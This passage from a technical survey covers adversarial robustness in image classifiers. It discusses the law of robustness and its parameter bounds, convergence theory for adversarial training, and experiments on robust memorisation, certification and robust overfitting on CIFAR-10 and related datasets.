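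Suppose a training set has two points on a line, at 0 with label −1 and at 1 with label +1. All three functions in the table fit both points.

| Function | Lipschitz constant L | Radius guaranteed by L | Actual radius with zero robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 up to x = 0.49, then rising to +1 at 0.51 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| −1 up to x = 0, then rising to +1 at 0.02 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

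With r = 0.4, the second function equals the label throughout both balls, so even its squared loss is zero. But it is 50 times as steep as the straight line. The third function has the same Lipschitz constant as the second but gives the wrong label to most of the right half of the first ball.

### One hidden unit per training point

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, asked how large a two-layer network must be to fit data with a small Lipschitz constant. Their inputs are random points on the unit sphere, and a coin flip decides each label. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of such points are about √2 apart, so smooth functions that fit them exist. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every network with k hidden units that fits N such points satisfies

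$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{N/k}$$

for some constant c. About N/d units are enough to fit the points, but the conjecture then puts the Lipschitz constant at √d or more, up to a constant factor. Keeping it bounded as d grows would take about N units, which is d times as many.

With N ReLU units, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} 10\,y_i\,\sigma(x_i\cdot x - 0.9)$$

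Each unit is active only on a small cap of the sphere around its own training point. The caps are disjoint for typical data, so the slope never exceeds 10. At xᵢ the inner product is 1, and the output is 10 × 0.1 × yᵢ = yᵢ.

Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on such data. As d grew, the largest gradient they measured stayed roughly constant in networks with N hidden units but grew roughly in proportion to √d in networks with 10N/d units. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when N is close to d.

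### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and most other parametrised functions. Let ν be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability, every function in a family with P parameters whose mean squared training error is at most ν − ε satisfies

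$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\nu}}\,\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network with k hidden units has about kd parameters, so for such networks this is the conjectured √(N/k). A bounded Lipschitz constant takes on the order of Nd parameters.

The proof is simplest for coin-flip labels and an exact fit. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data is drawn, has an output close to its average at nearly every input. The average cannot be close to both −1 and +1, so there is at least one label that the function rarely outputs. The chance that it outputs that label at a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the N training points have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is at most about e^(−Nd/L²).

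A family with P bounded parameters contains only about e^P noticeably different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For the family to have a reasonable chance of containing a function that fits the data, P must be at least about Nd/L², so L must be at least about √(Nd/P).

This rate is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke place a cone at each training point, with a height equal to the label. If the points are at least 1 apart, cones of radius 1/2 do not overlap, and the function has a slope of 2. Storing the points and their labels takes N(d + 1) numbers. With fewer parameters, they first project the data onto P/N dimensions. This multiplies distances by about √(P/(Nd)), so the slope rises by a factor of about √(Nd/P).

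Shared weights count only once in P, so the law also covers convolutional networks. For a network of depth D, the proven bound uses DP instead of P, unless the product of the layers' norms grows at most polynomially. The theorem is about squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to a broad family of losses, including common classification losses.

### Label noise, isoperimetry and bounded weights

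The theorem requires labels that are partly random. Otherwise, the labels could come from a smooth function with few parameters, such as a linear function with d weights, and a small network could fit any number of examples smoothly. The theorem also requires the training error to be below the noise level. With random labels of ±1, the constant function f(x) = 0 has a squared error of 1, exactly the noise level, and a Lipschitz constant of zero. Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law may hold without noise, but a proof would have to consider which functions training finds.

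Isoperimetry is the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. A distribution has it, with constant c, if every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big] \;\le\; 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for every t ≥ 0. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere has this property with c close to 1, as does a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, provided that the number of components is small compared with N.

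Without isoperimetry, the factor d can be far too large. Suppose 50,000 inputs with 3,072 coordinates lie on the unit sphere of a fixed 200-dimensional subspace. Random points on that sphere are still almost certain to be at least 1 apart, so the bumps work as before. They now need only 200 coordinates and a label for each point, or about 10 million numbers instead of 154 million. The law still holds, but with 200 in place of d.

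*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order √(N/P) on the slope for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region. Ignoring constants, this bound is below 1 for every overparameterised network. The paper also proves a bound of order N^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, because some points must be close together when a bounded region contains very many of them. At CIFAR-10's size, N^(1/d) is only 1.004.

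*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) recovers the full √(Nd/P) rate under the weaker condition that the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially, rather than as fast as a Gaussian tail. However, the theorem covers at most about 16 parameters per training example, so in high dimensions it applies only to networks with far fewer than Nd parameters.

The weights must be bounded because the proof counts distinguishable functions, and one real number of unlimited size can select among any number of them. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a three-layer network that has a single adjustable parameter:

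1. They divide the unit sphere into 2^d cells by the signs of the coordinates.
2. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells +1 or −1. For each one, the network contains a function that gives those labels away from the cell edges and has a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) at most.
3. The adjustable parameter selects one of these functions. All other weights are fixed before the data are drawn.
4. If N is at most 2^d/100, most training points are alone in their cells, so some setting fits at least three quarters of the labels exactly.

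With P = 1, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order √(Nd), which is exponentially larger than d^(3/2) when N is close to 2^d/100. The network's activation function is not ReLU, and Bubeck and Sellke could not describe it explicitly. They leave open whether ReLU networks with unbounded weights can violate the law in the same way.

### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The original conjecture placed no limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, claims a proof for every continuous piecewise-linear activation, including ReLU, up to one logarithm. For inputs from the unit sphere (d ≥ 3) or a Gaussian distribution, a network with k hidden units that fits coin-flip labels satisfies

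$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{k\,\log(CkNd)}}$$

A ReLU unit is zero on one side of a hyperplane and linear on the other, so the network's output has a kink along that hyperplane. Shmalo first merges units that share a hyperplane and writes each remaining unit as ασ(u·x − t), where u has length 1. Each hyperplane then contains a point that lies on none of the others. Moving through that point in the direction u changes the slope by exactly α, because no other unit switches on or off there. The slope must lie between −L and L on both sides, so |α| is at most 2L.

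Units with large weights therefore cannot cancel each other's slopes unless their kinks coincide. For example, in one dimension, 1000σ(x) − 1000σ(x − 0.001) never exceeds 1, but its slope is 1,000 between the two kinks. If the kinks coincide, the units merge into one with a smaller weight. So every network with a small Lipschitz constant has an equivalent form with bounded weights, and the counting argument applies again.

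The argument fails on a circle, where each unit's line crosses it at only two points. Other units' lines can pass through the same points, so the kinks can cancel. The argument also fails for smooth activations, which have no kinks.

The proof does not appear to have been peer reviewed. The manuscript, dated 7 July 2026, lists no journal or conference, and Peter later cites it as a preprint.

Shmalo also trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions while penalising an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The measured constant fell only from 5.5 with 24 hidden units to 4.8 with 384, while √(N/k) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The extra units did little to make the fit smoother, although the optimisation may not have found the smoothest fit. Peter also cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that random-feature models remain sensitive to small input changes however many parameters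 they have.

### Why small balls need fewer parameters

Kim and colleagues need √N parameters for very small balls, which is compatible with the law because their network is extremely steep between the balls. For N = 50,000, its rounding ramps have a slope of at least 200,000 in the network's rescaled coordinates. The network also uses the very long weights from Vardi and colleagues, which make the logarithmic factor in the law very large.

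Even a smooth network needs fewer than Nd parameters if the balls are small. A Lipschitz constant just below 1/r is enough to protect balls of radius r. For random points on the sphere, s is about 0.7, so putting L = 1/r into the law gives a requirement of order Ndρ², which falls to order N when ρ is 1/√d. With CIFAR-10's N and d and ρ = 0.3, the requirement is about 14 million parameters. This matches the estimate for the sparse network that projects Euclidean balls before fitting them, because both estimates come from storing N points in about ρ²d dimensions.

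For balls that nearly touch, the shattering bound of order √(Nd) holds even for weights of unlimited precision. With 32-bit weights, an architecture with P parameters can represent at most 2^(32P) functions, so shattering the same roughly Nd/2 points takes at least about Nd/64 parameters, or 2.4 million at CIFAR-10's size. Like the law, this bound grows in proportion to Nd, but it does not limit the slope between the balls.

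### Estimates for real datasets

For CIFAR-10, Nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WideResNet-34-10 has 30% of that number of parameters, and ResNet-18 has 7%. Ignoring constants, √(Nd/P) is 1.8 for WideResNet-34-10 and 3.7 for ResNet-18.

However, we cannot read 154 million as a literal minimum, because Peter's version of the theorem, which gives every constant explicitly, includes a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with an isoperimetry constant of 1 and the most favourable values for everything else, the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for families with fewer than about 150 parameters.

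Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so Nd is 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. This gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experiments than the older rule of one parameter per example.

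The comparison is also loose in other ways. The law relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, but the experiments measured accuracy on new images under maximum-norm perturbations. MNIST has no obvious noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke substitute the fraction of test images that good models misclassify, which is a few per cent.

For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks are too small. The estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension of roughly 2,000, about a hundredth of the 200,000 input values. With the usual ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, it falls to about 2.6 billion parameters.

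Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet. With that value and 1.28 million images, Nd is 51 million, which is fewer parameters than networks already had in 2021. They give one reason to prefer a larger value: data confined to a region of radius R below 1 behave as if their dimension were 1/R² times as large.

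## Whether training reaches zero adversarial loss

A network that fits every ball exists whenever ρ is below 1, but so far its weights have come from explicit formulas. In practice, training has to find the weights by gradient descent from a random start, using an attack such as PGD to approximate the worst case.

### Finding the weights of a tiny network

Yu and colleagues prove that finding weights with zero robust error can be intractable even for a two-layer network with two hidden units. A fast method for deciding, for every dataset and radius, whether such weights exist would also solve reversible 6-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem. The task in 6-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition has six parts, at least one of which must hold. "Reversible" means that negating all the variables never changes whether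 the conditions are met. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including gradient descent, finds suitable weights for every dataset that has them.

The proof does not extend to large networks. For the architecture of Yu and colleagues' exact-label network, the answer is yes whenever ρ is below 1. A network such as ResNet-18 lies between these two cases. Yu and colleagues call the general question very challenging and note that every NP-hardness result for ordinary memorisation also concerns small networks.

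Those older results predicted poorly how training behaves in practice. Training even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard in the worst case, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues easily trained networks to fit random labels. When a network has many more units than it needs, many settings of its weights fit the data, and gradient descent has to find only one of them.

### Training that barely moves the weights

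Most proofs that gradient descent succeeds apply to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Researchers call this the lazy regime, or the neural tangent kernel regime. Take a two-layer network with m hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

where each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, each wⱼ starts as a standard Gaussian vector, and inputs have length 1. Suppose that training moves every wⱼ by at most C/√m. One unit can then change the output by at most C/m, but all m units together can change it by C. In a wider network each unit moves less, while the output can change just as much.

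A unit can switch on or off at x only if wⱼ·x starts within C/√m of zero, which happens with probability about 0.8C/√m. With m = 10,000 units and C = 1, fewer than 1% of units can switch. If no unit switched, the output would be a linear function of the weights and the usual losses would be convex in them, so gradient descent could not get stuck in a bad local minimum.

The neural tangent kernel describes how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. For this network, as the width grows, it tends to

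$$K(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\,\frac{\pi-\varphi}{2\pi}$$

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. The kernel stays almost fixed during lazy training, so the training amounts to fitting a function built from this kernel.

Adversarial training complicates the proof because the training inputs depend on the weights. A tiny change in the weights can make the attack choose a different input, so the loss can jump. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, get around this with a tool from online learning. They treat the attack as an opponent that supplies a new loss function at every step. If those losses are convex, gradient descent does almost as well on average as any fixed set of weights W* would have done on the same inputs. Every input lies in its ball, so the loss of W* on these inputs is at most its true adversarial training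 loss. Together, these two facts give

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{attack}}(W_t) \;\le\; L_{\text{worst}}(W^*) + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the loss on the inputs that the attack found, averaged over T steps. The first term on the right is the true worst-case loss of W*, which can be any set of weights near the initial ones.

The argument assumes nothing about how good the attack is, so the conclusion holds only for that attack. For example, the attack could return every image unchanged, in which case the theorem describes ordinary training. If the attack always found the worst input, the theorem would bound the true adversarial training loss, but PGD is not guaranteed to find it.

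### The width that the convergence theorems require

For deep ReLU networks with H trained layers, Gao and colleagues require a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least of order d². R limits how far the weights may move, and the algorithm projects them back into the allowed region after every step. At this width, the attack loss comes within ε of the lowest worst-case loss in that region. Ignoring constants, the required width is about 10²⁷ for 18 layers, ε = 0.1 and R = 1. They acknowledge that extra depth can only make their bound worse.

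For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, they drop the projection and need a width of order R⁴/ε². They also show that the attack loss falls below ε if some function built from the kernel stays within ε of the right label throughout every ball. This condition holds if the kernel can approximate every continuous function and ρ is below 1. But the required R depends on the dataset and can be very large. For the squared ReLU, the only activation for which they work out R, the width grows exponentially with the input dimension.

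Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove the exponential dependence on d for two-layer networks with ordinary ReLUs. They first write down a simple function that fits the balls:

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x)$$

Here q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when its argument is near 1 and close to 0 when its argument is clearly smaller. They then show that a wide network can approximate f* while its weights stay close to their random initial values.

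The difficulty depends on how sharply q has to rise. For inputs of length 1, xᵢ·x equals 1 − ‖xᵢ − x‖²/2. Inside the ball of radius r around xᵢ, xᵢ·x is therefore at least 1 − r²/2. If every two training points are at least δ apart, xᵢ·x is at most 1 − (δ − r)²/2 inside any other ball. The gap between these bounds is γ/2, where γ = δ(δ − 2r), and q must rise from about 0 to about 1 within it. A smaller γ requires a polynomial q of higher degree, and the width needed in the proof is a polynomial in d and (N/ε)^(1/γ).

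For random points on the input space, δ is about 1.22. With r = 0.05, this makes γ about 1.4, so the required width is an ordinary polynomial in N. With the same radius but δ = 0.2, γ is only 0.02, and (N/ε)^(1/γ) has 285 digits for N = 50,000 and ε = 0.1.

Unlike the half-separation s, δ also depends on pairs with the same label, so two nearly identical photographs of one cat are enough to make the bound useless. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues suggest leaving out the few closest images and accepting errors on them.

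Both theorems guarantee a loss below any chosen ε, but not a loss of exactly zero. As with cross-entropy, a small enough average loss still rules out errors, at least on the inputs that the attack found. With N training examples, labels of ±1 and the loss |f(x) − y|, ε would have to be below 1/N to rule them out, or 0.00002 for CIFAR-10.

### No robust network close to the start

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They show that if every wⱼ in the two-layer network above stays within C/√m of its initial value, one gradient step on the input is enough to change the predicted class.

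At random initialization, the network's output at a given input has magnitude around 1, but its gradient with respect to the input has length √(d/2), or about 39 for CIFAR-10's dimension. The allowed weight changes shift both by at most a constant independent of d. If the output is 1, moving the input by about 1/39 of its length against the gradient brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step changes its sign. This requires the gradient to stay roughly the same along the way, and most of the proof shows that it does.

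It follows that, with high probability over the random start, every network in the region has a robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any data distribution on the unit sphere. Wang and colleagues present it as a result about test error, but it also covers the distribution that gives equal weight to each of the N training points, so robust training error is at least 0.9 too. Balls of this radius around typical random points on the sphere are far from touching, so networks that fit them exist, but none lies in the region.

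The result covers every set of weights in the region, whether adversarial training or another method produced them. It also covers positive multiples of those weights, because rescaling them does not change the predicted class.

The convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues and the negative result of Wang and colleagues can both hold, probably because they involve different starting weights. Gao and colleagues start the hidden units of their two-layer network in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, so the output and its gradient are zero everywhere at first. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues use output weights of size m^(−1/3), which makes the initial gradient shrink to zero as the width grows. The negative proof depends on a random initial slope of length √(d/2), which training does not have to overcome in either case. Wang and colleagues also argue that the results do not conflict,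 but they give a less convincing explanation, that the theorem's assumption about the kernel may be false, and mention the pairing as a potentially unimportant difference.

The results also differ in how much movement they allow. Wang and colleagues keep C constant as d grows, but in the two convergence theorems, R can depend on the data and become very large.

| Result | Network | Width | Conclusion |
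|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | At least order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and d² | Attack loss within ε of the best worst-case loss near the start |
| Gao and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | At least order R⁴/ε², with R depending on the data | Attack loss below ε, given the assumption about the kernel |
| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | At least a polynomial in d and (N/ε)^(1/γ) | Attack loss below ε |
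| Wang and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU, unpaired random start | Between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants | Robust error at least 0.9 for all weights within C/√m of the start |

Ignoring constants, the negative theorem also covers no network at CIFAR-10's dimension, d = 3,072, because it requires a width of at least about 230 million and at most about 960. A width can satisfy both limits only once d reaches about 3 million. Wang and colleagues' experiments are more informative about networks of ordinary size. Robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move farther from their initial values, which suggests that adversarial training works best outside the regime where the theory is most complete.

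### Larger networks fit better

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects PGD training. In their MNIST experiments, at a radius of 0.3, they started with a convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second, and a hidden layer of 64 units, and then repeatedly doubled these numbers. Some small networks in these experiments predicted one class for every input.

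The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The table gives the final cross-entropy on the kind of inputs used in training, and accuracy on test images attacked with PGD.

| Training inputs | Training loss, original width | Training loss, ten times wider | Test accuracy under PGD, original width | Test accuracy under PGD, ten times wider |
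|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 0.0036 | 0.0037 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 0.0115 | 0.0056 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 1.11 | 0.0218 | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The original network fits unperturbed images almost perfectly, but its loss under PGD is nearly half the 2.30 expected from guessing among ten classes. Widening the network makes the PGD loss about 50 times smaller. With the resulting average loss of 0.0218, the network could still misclassify up to 3.1% of the examples.

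Test accuracy under PGD rose by only 2.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement was in fitting the training set.

The middle row shows why a convergence theorem that covers only the training attack guarantees little about other attacks. The wider network reached a loss of 0.0056 on one-step examples and correctly classified 95.1% of test images under the same one-step attack, but none under PGD.

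Mądry and colleagues attribute the failures to insufficient capacity, although their experiments do not rule out a failure of training.

### Adversarial training on random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues with adversarial training in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They trained WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer version of WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using either the true labels or labels drawn uniformly at random. Random labels have no pattern across images, so the network can fit them only by memorising each ball separately.

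They compared ordinary PGD training with TRADES, whose objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \beta\max_{x'\in B(x_i,r)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big\}$$

The first part is cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities at x′ differ from those at the unperturbed image and does not use the label. The number β, which Dong and colleagues set to 6, controls the balance between the two parts.

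With the true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.55%. The table gives results for TRADES.

| Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy, unperturbed | Training accuracy under PGD | Test accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.73% | 99.65% | 37.47% |
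| Random | None | 99.80% | 99.55% | 0.15% |
| Random | Weight decay | 99.84% | 99.53% | 0.23% |
| Random | Dropout | 99.15% | 92.23% | 0.17% |
| Random | Crops and flips | 99.36% | 86.10% | 0.24% |
| Random | Crops, flips and weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 0.24% |

Regularisation has little effect on accuracy on the unperturbed images, but accuracy under PGD falls by 30 percentage points in the last row. Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect the network's ability to memorise adversarial examples. Random crops and flips may partly explain the fall, because they turn each image into many versions, each with its own ball, so the network has far more to fit.

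The result without regularisation is the best evidence that an ordinary-sized network can come close to robust memorisation, though the network still failed to fit 0.45% of the training set, or 225 images. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the 3.8 billion that the general upper bound gives for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.3. Random labels are harder, with a ratio of about 0.5 in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

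Dong and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and with Euclidean balls of radius 1. On SVHN, TRADES did not reach 100% with random labels, possibly because balls with different labels overlapped.

### Why PGD training fails where TRADES succeeds

The failure of PGD training had little to do with network size or overlap between the balls. Dong and colleagues tried much larger networks, including WideResNet-70-16, as well as one-step attacks, three optimisers and several learning-rate schedules, but training still failed. PGD training converged at a radius of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above, even though the balls are far apart at 2/255 (ρ ≈ 0.13 with Yang and colleagues' random labels).

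Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. A slight change in the weights can move the worst input to a different part of the ball, which abruptly changes the gradient used for training. For example, let f(x) = wx, with a training point at x = 0 labelled +1 and a ball of radius r = 1. When w changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the worst input moves from −1 to +1, and the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w changes from about 1/2 to about −1/2. At the unperturbed point, the gradient is zero whether w is positive or negative.

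They prove a general limit on the size of such jumps. Let J be the largest loss in the ball and ℓ the loss at its centre, and suppose that moving the input by a distance u changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most Ku. Then for any two sets of weights,

$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\nabla \ell(\theta_1)-\nabla \ell(\theta_2)\rVert + 2rK$$

The extra term 2rK does not shrink when the two sets of weights are close together. In the one-weight model, K is 1/2 near w = 0, so 2rK is 1, exactly the size of the jump. But the inequality is only an upper bound, so it is consistent with large jumps but does not prove that real networks have them. The explanation therefore depends on measurements.

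Dong and colleagues moved a newly initialised network's weights a short distance in a random direction. The gradient of PGD training changed abruptly, while the gradient of TRADES changed much more smoothly. The direction of the gradients for the same data also changed more from one epoch to the next during PGD training than during TRADES training.

TRADES avoids the problem by learning in two stages. At first, its cross-entropy term has a much larger gradient than its divergence term, so the network memorises the unperturbed images. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy on those images rises while accuracy under PGD does not. The divergence term then becomes more important and spreads each image's label across the perturbation ball around it.

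Dong and colleagues tested this explanation directly by training on a weighted average of the loss on unperturbed images and the PGD loss, gradually raising the weight of the PGD loss from 0 to 1. Training on random labels then converged, even though the final objective was the same one on which ordinary PGD training had failed. The network could therefore represent a good solution, but ordinary PGD training had not reached it from a random start. The small networks of Mądry and colleagues may have failed at least partly for the same reason.

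With the true labels, many images of each class push the weights in the same direction, which probably outweighs the instability. Consistent with this, PGD training also failed when Dong and colleagues randomised 80% of the labels.

Failures at larger radii are harder to interpret because balls can overlap. At 16/255, TRADES still converged on random labels. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% accuracy under PGD, even with the true labels, and Dong and colleagues again attribute this to unstable gradients. But ρ for the true labels is about 1.18 at that radius, so at least two balls overlap and perfect robust accuracy is impossible. Overlap is unlikely to be the main cause, since two balls of this radius overlap only if their centers are less than 0.251 apart, and the average distance from an image to the nearest one with another label is 0.479.

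At a radius of 64/255, where PGD training failed on the true labels and TRADES reached about 50%, the balls around two images overlap if the images are less than 0.502 apart, so many images must conflict with at least one other. The number of errors this forces depends on whether most of the conflicts involve the same few images, such as very plain ones.

### How far stronger attacks lower the figures

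The 99.55% robust accuracy was measured with a 10-step PGD attack, so the true robust error may be higher than 0.45%. Dong and colleagues report results for stronger attacks only on test images, with ResNet-18 networks trained on the true labels. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which is a random search that uses no gradients. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset and training method | 10-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | AutoAttack |
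|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 44.9% | 42.7% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.5% | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| SVHN, PGD | 47.0% | 42.9% | 38.2% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 57.0% | 50.2% | 38.9% |

AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by 18 points on SVHN with TRADES. Extra PGD steps account for less than half of that 18-point drop, so running PGD for longer is not a sufficient check.

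These drops can't be assumed to carry over to training images. Training pushes the loss down in the balls around those images, so the network may be more reliable there. It may also have learned to resist only the particular search used in training. Testing the random-label network with AutoAttack on its own training set would help distinguish these possibilities.

PGD's search for adversarial examples failed badly on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. They first reported that the network stayed quite accurate under Euclidean perturbations as large as 4.5. In a later version of the paper, they found that a gradient-free attack reduced its accuracy far more than PGD did. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which probably hid the gradient that PGD needs.

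### What interval certification can and cannot prove

Certification computes an upper bound on the loss in each ball. The true robust error therefore lies between the error that an attack finds and the certified error, which counts every example not certified as robust. Only a certified error of zero would prove that a trained network has zero robust error.

The simplest method, interval certification, starts with the range of each input coordinate in the ball, computes the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. It is fast, but it treats the units as if they could all take their worst values at once.

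For example, take three points on a line, at 0, 2 and 4, with labels +1, −1 and +1, so s = 1. The network f(x) = σ(x − 2) + σ(2 − x) − 1 equals |x − 2| − 1 and has zero robust error at every radius below 1. In the middle ball with r = 0.8, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.8. The interval method adds the two maxima and subtracts 1, which gives an upper bound of 0.6. The true maximum is −0.2, because the two units are never active together. The method therefore fails to certify one of the three balls, although the network classifies all three correctly.

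With other weights, the interval method certifies all three balls at this radius with zero hinge loss. One example is the network 5σ(x − 2.8) + 5σ(1.2 − x) − 1, in which both units output zero throughout the middle ball.

However, no two-layer ReLU network passes the interval test on these three points at every radius below 1. In one dimension, each unit's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises as x increases. Let I be the sum of the contributions that never fall, and D the sum of the rest, including the output bias. On an interval from a to b, the method's upper bound is I(b) + D(a) and its lower bound is I(a) + D(b). If the network passed at every radius below 1, then by continuity, at radius 1:

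- The left ball gives I(−1) + D(1) ≥ 0.
- The middle ball gives I(3) + D(1) ≤ 0.
- The right ball gives I(3) + D(5) ≥ 0.

The first two lines make I constant from −1 to 3, and the last two make D constant from 1 to 5. The output is then constant from 1 to 3, and the first line makes it at least zero. But it has to be negative at x = 2.

This limit still allows certified zero error at any particular radius. For two classes and maximum-norm balls, a variant of Yu and colleagues' construction gives each training point a bump that equals 1 inside that point's ball and 0 inside every ball with the other label. The network adds up these bumps, each with the sign of its point's label. The interval method certifies this network for any ρ below 1 because it can check each coordinate separately, but the weights have to be chosen for the given radius.

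Training only against PGD does not encourage such weights. Consider a dense network with CIFAR-10 inputs, hidden layers of 512 units and the usual random starting weights. A radius of 8/255 gives a typical first-layer unit a range of about ±2 before the ReLU, already wider than its usual values. The range grows to about ±25 in the second layer and ±320 in the third. Exact methods avoid this growth by treating each uncertain unit as two cases, on and off, but k uncertain units can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations.

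A large uncertified error on a PGD-trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network misclassifies any input in the perturbation ball. Training can instead minimise the certified upper bound on the loss, and Gao and colleagues say that their convergence analysis extends to this case. The guarantee would cover every input in the ball, but it would still require that some network near the initialisation has a small certified loss.

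## Robust overfitting in trained networks

In ordinary training, a network can usually fit its training images completely without losing accuracy on new ones. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarial training on four image datasets leads to robust overfitting, in which robust test error reaches a low point partway through training and then rises.

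### How much robustness the networks lose

Rice and colleagues trained most of their networks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. They used a 10-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and SVHN. They usually trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, but used WideResNet-28-10 for maximum-norm balls on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they continued training ResNet-50 networks that were already robustly trained.

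In the table, "lowest" is the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and "final" is its average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Maximum | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | Euclidean | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
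| CIFAR-100 | Maximum | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | Maximum | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | see below | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The paper gives the Euclidean radius for ImageNet as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The attack used a step size of 0.5, which makes sense only for a radius of 3. The final ImageNet figures are much noisier than the others. In the maximum norm, the error varied by about 9 percentage points from epoch to epoch.

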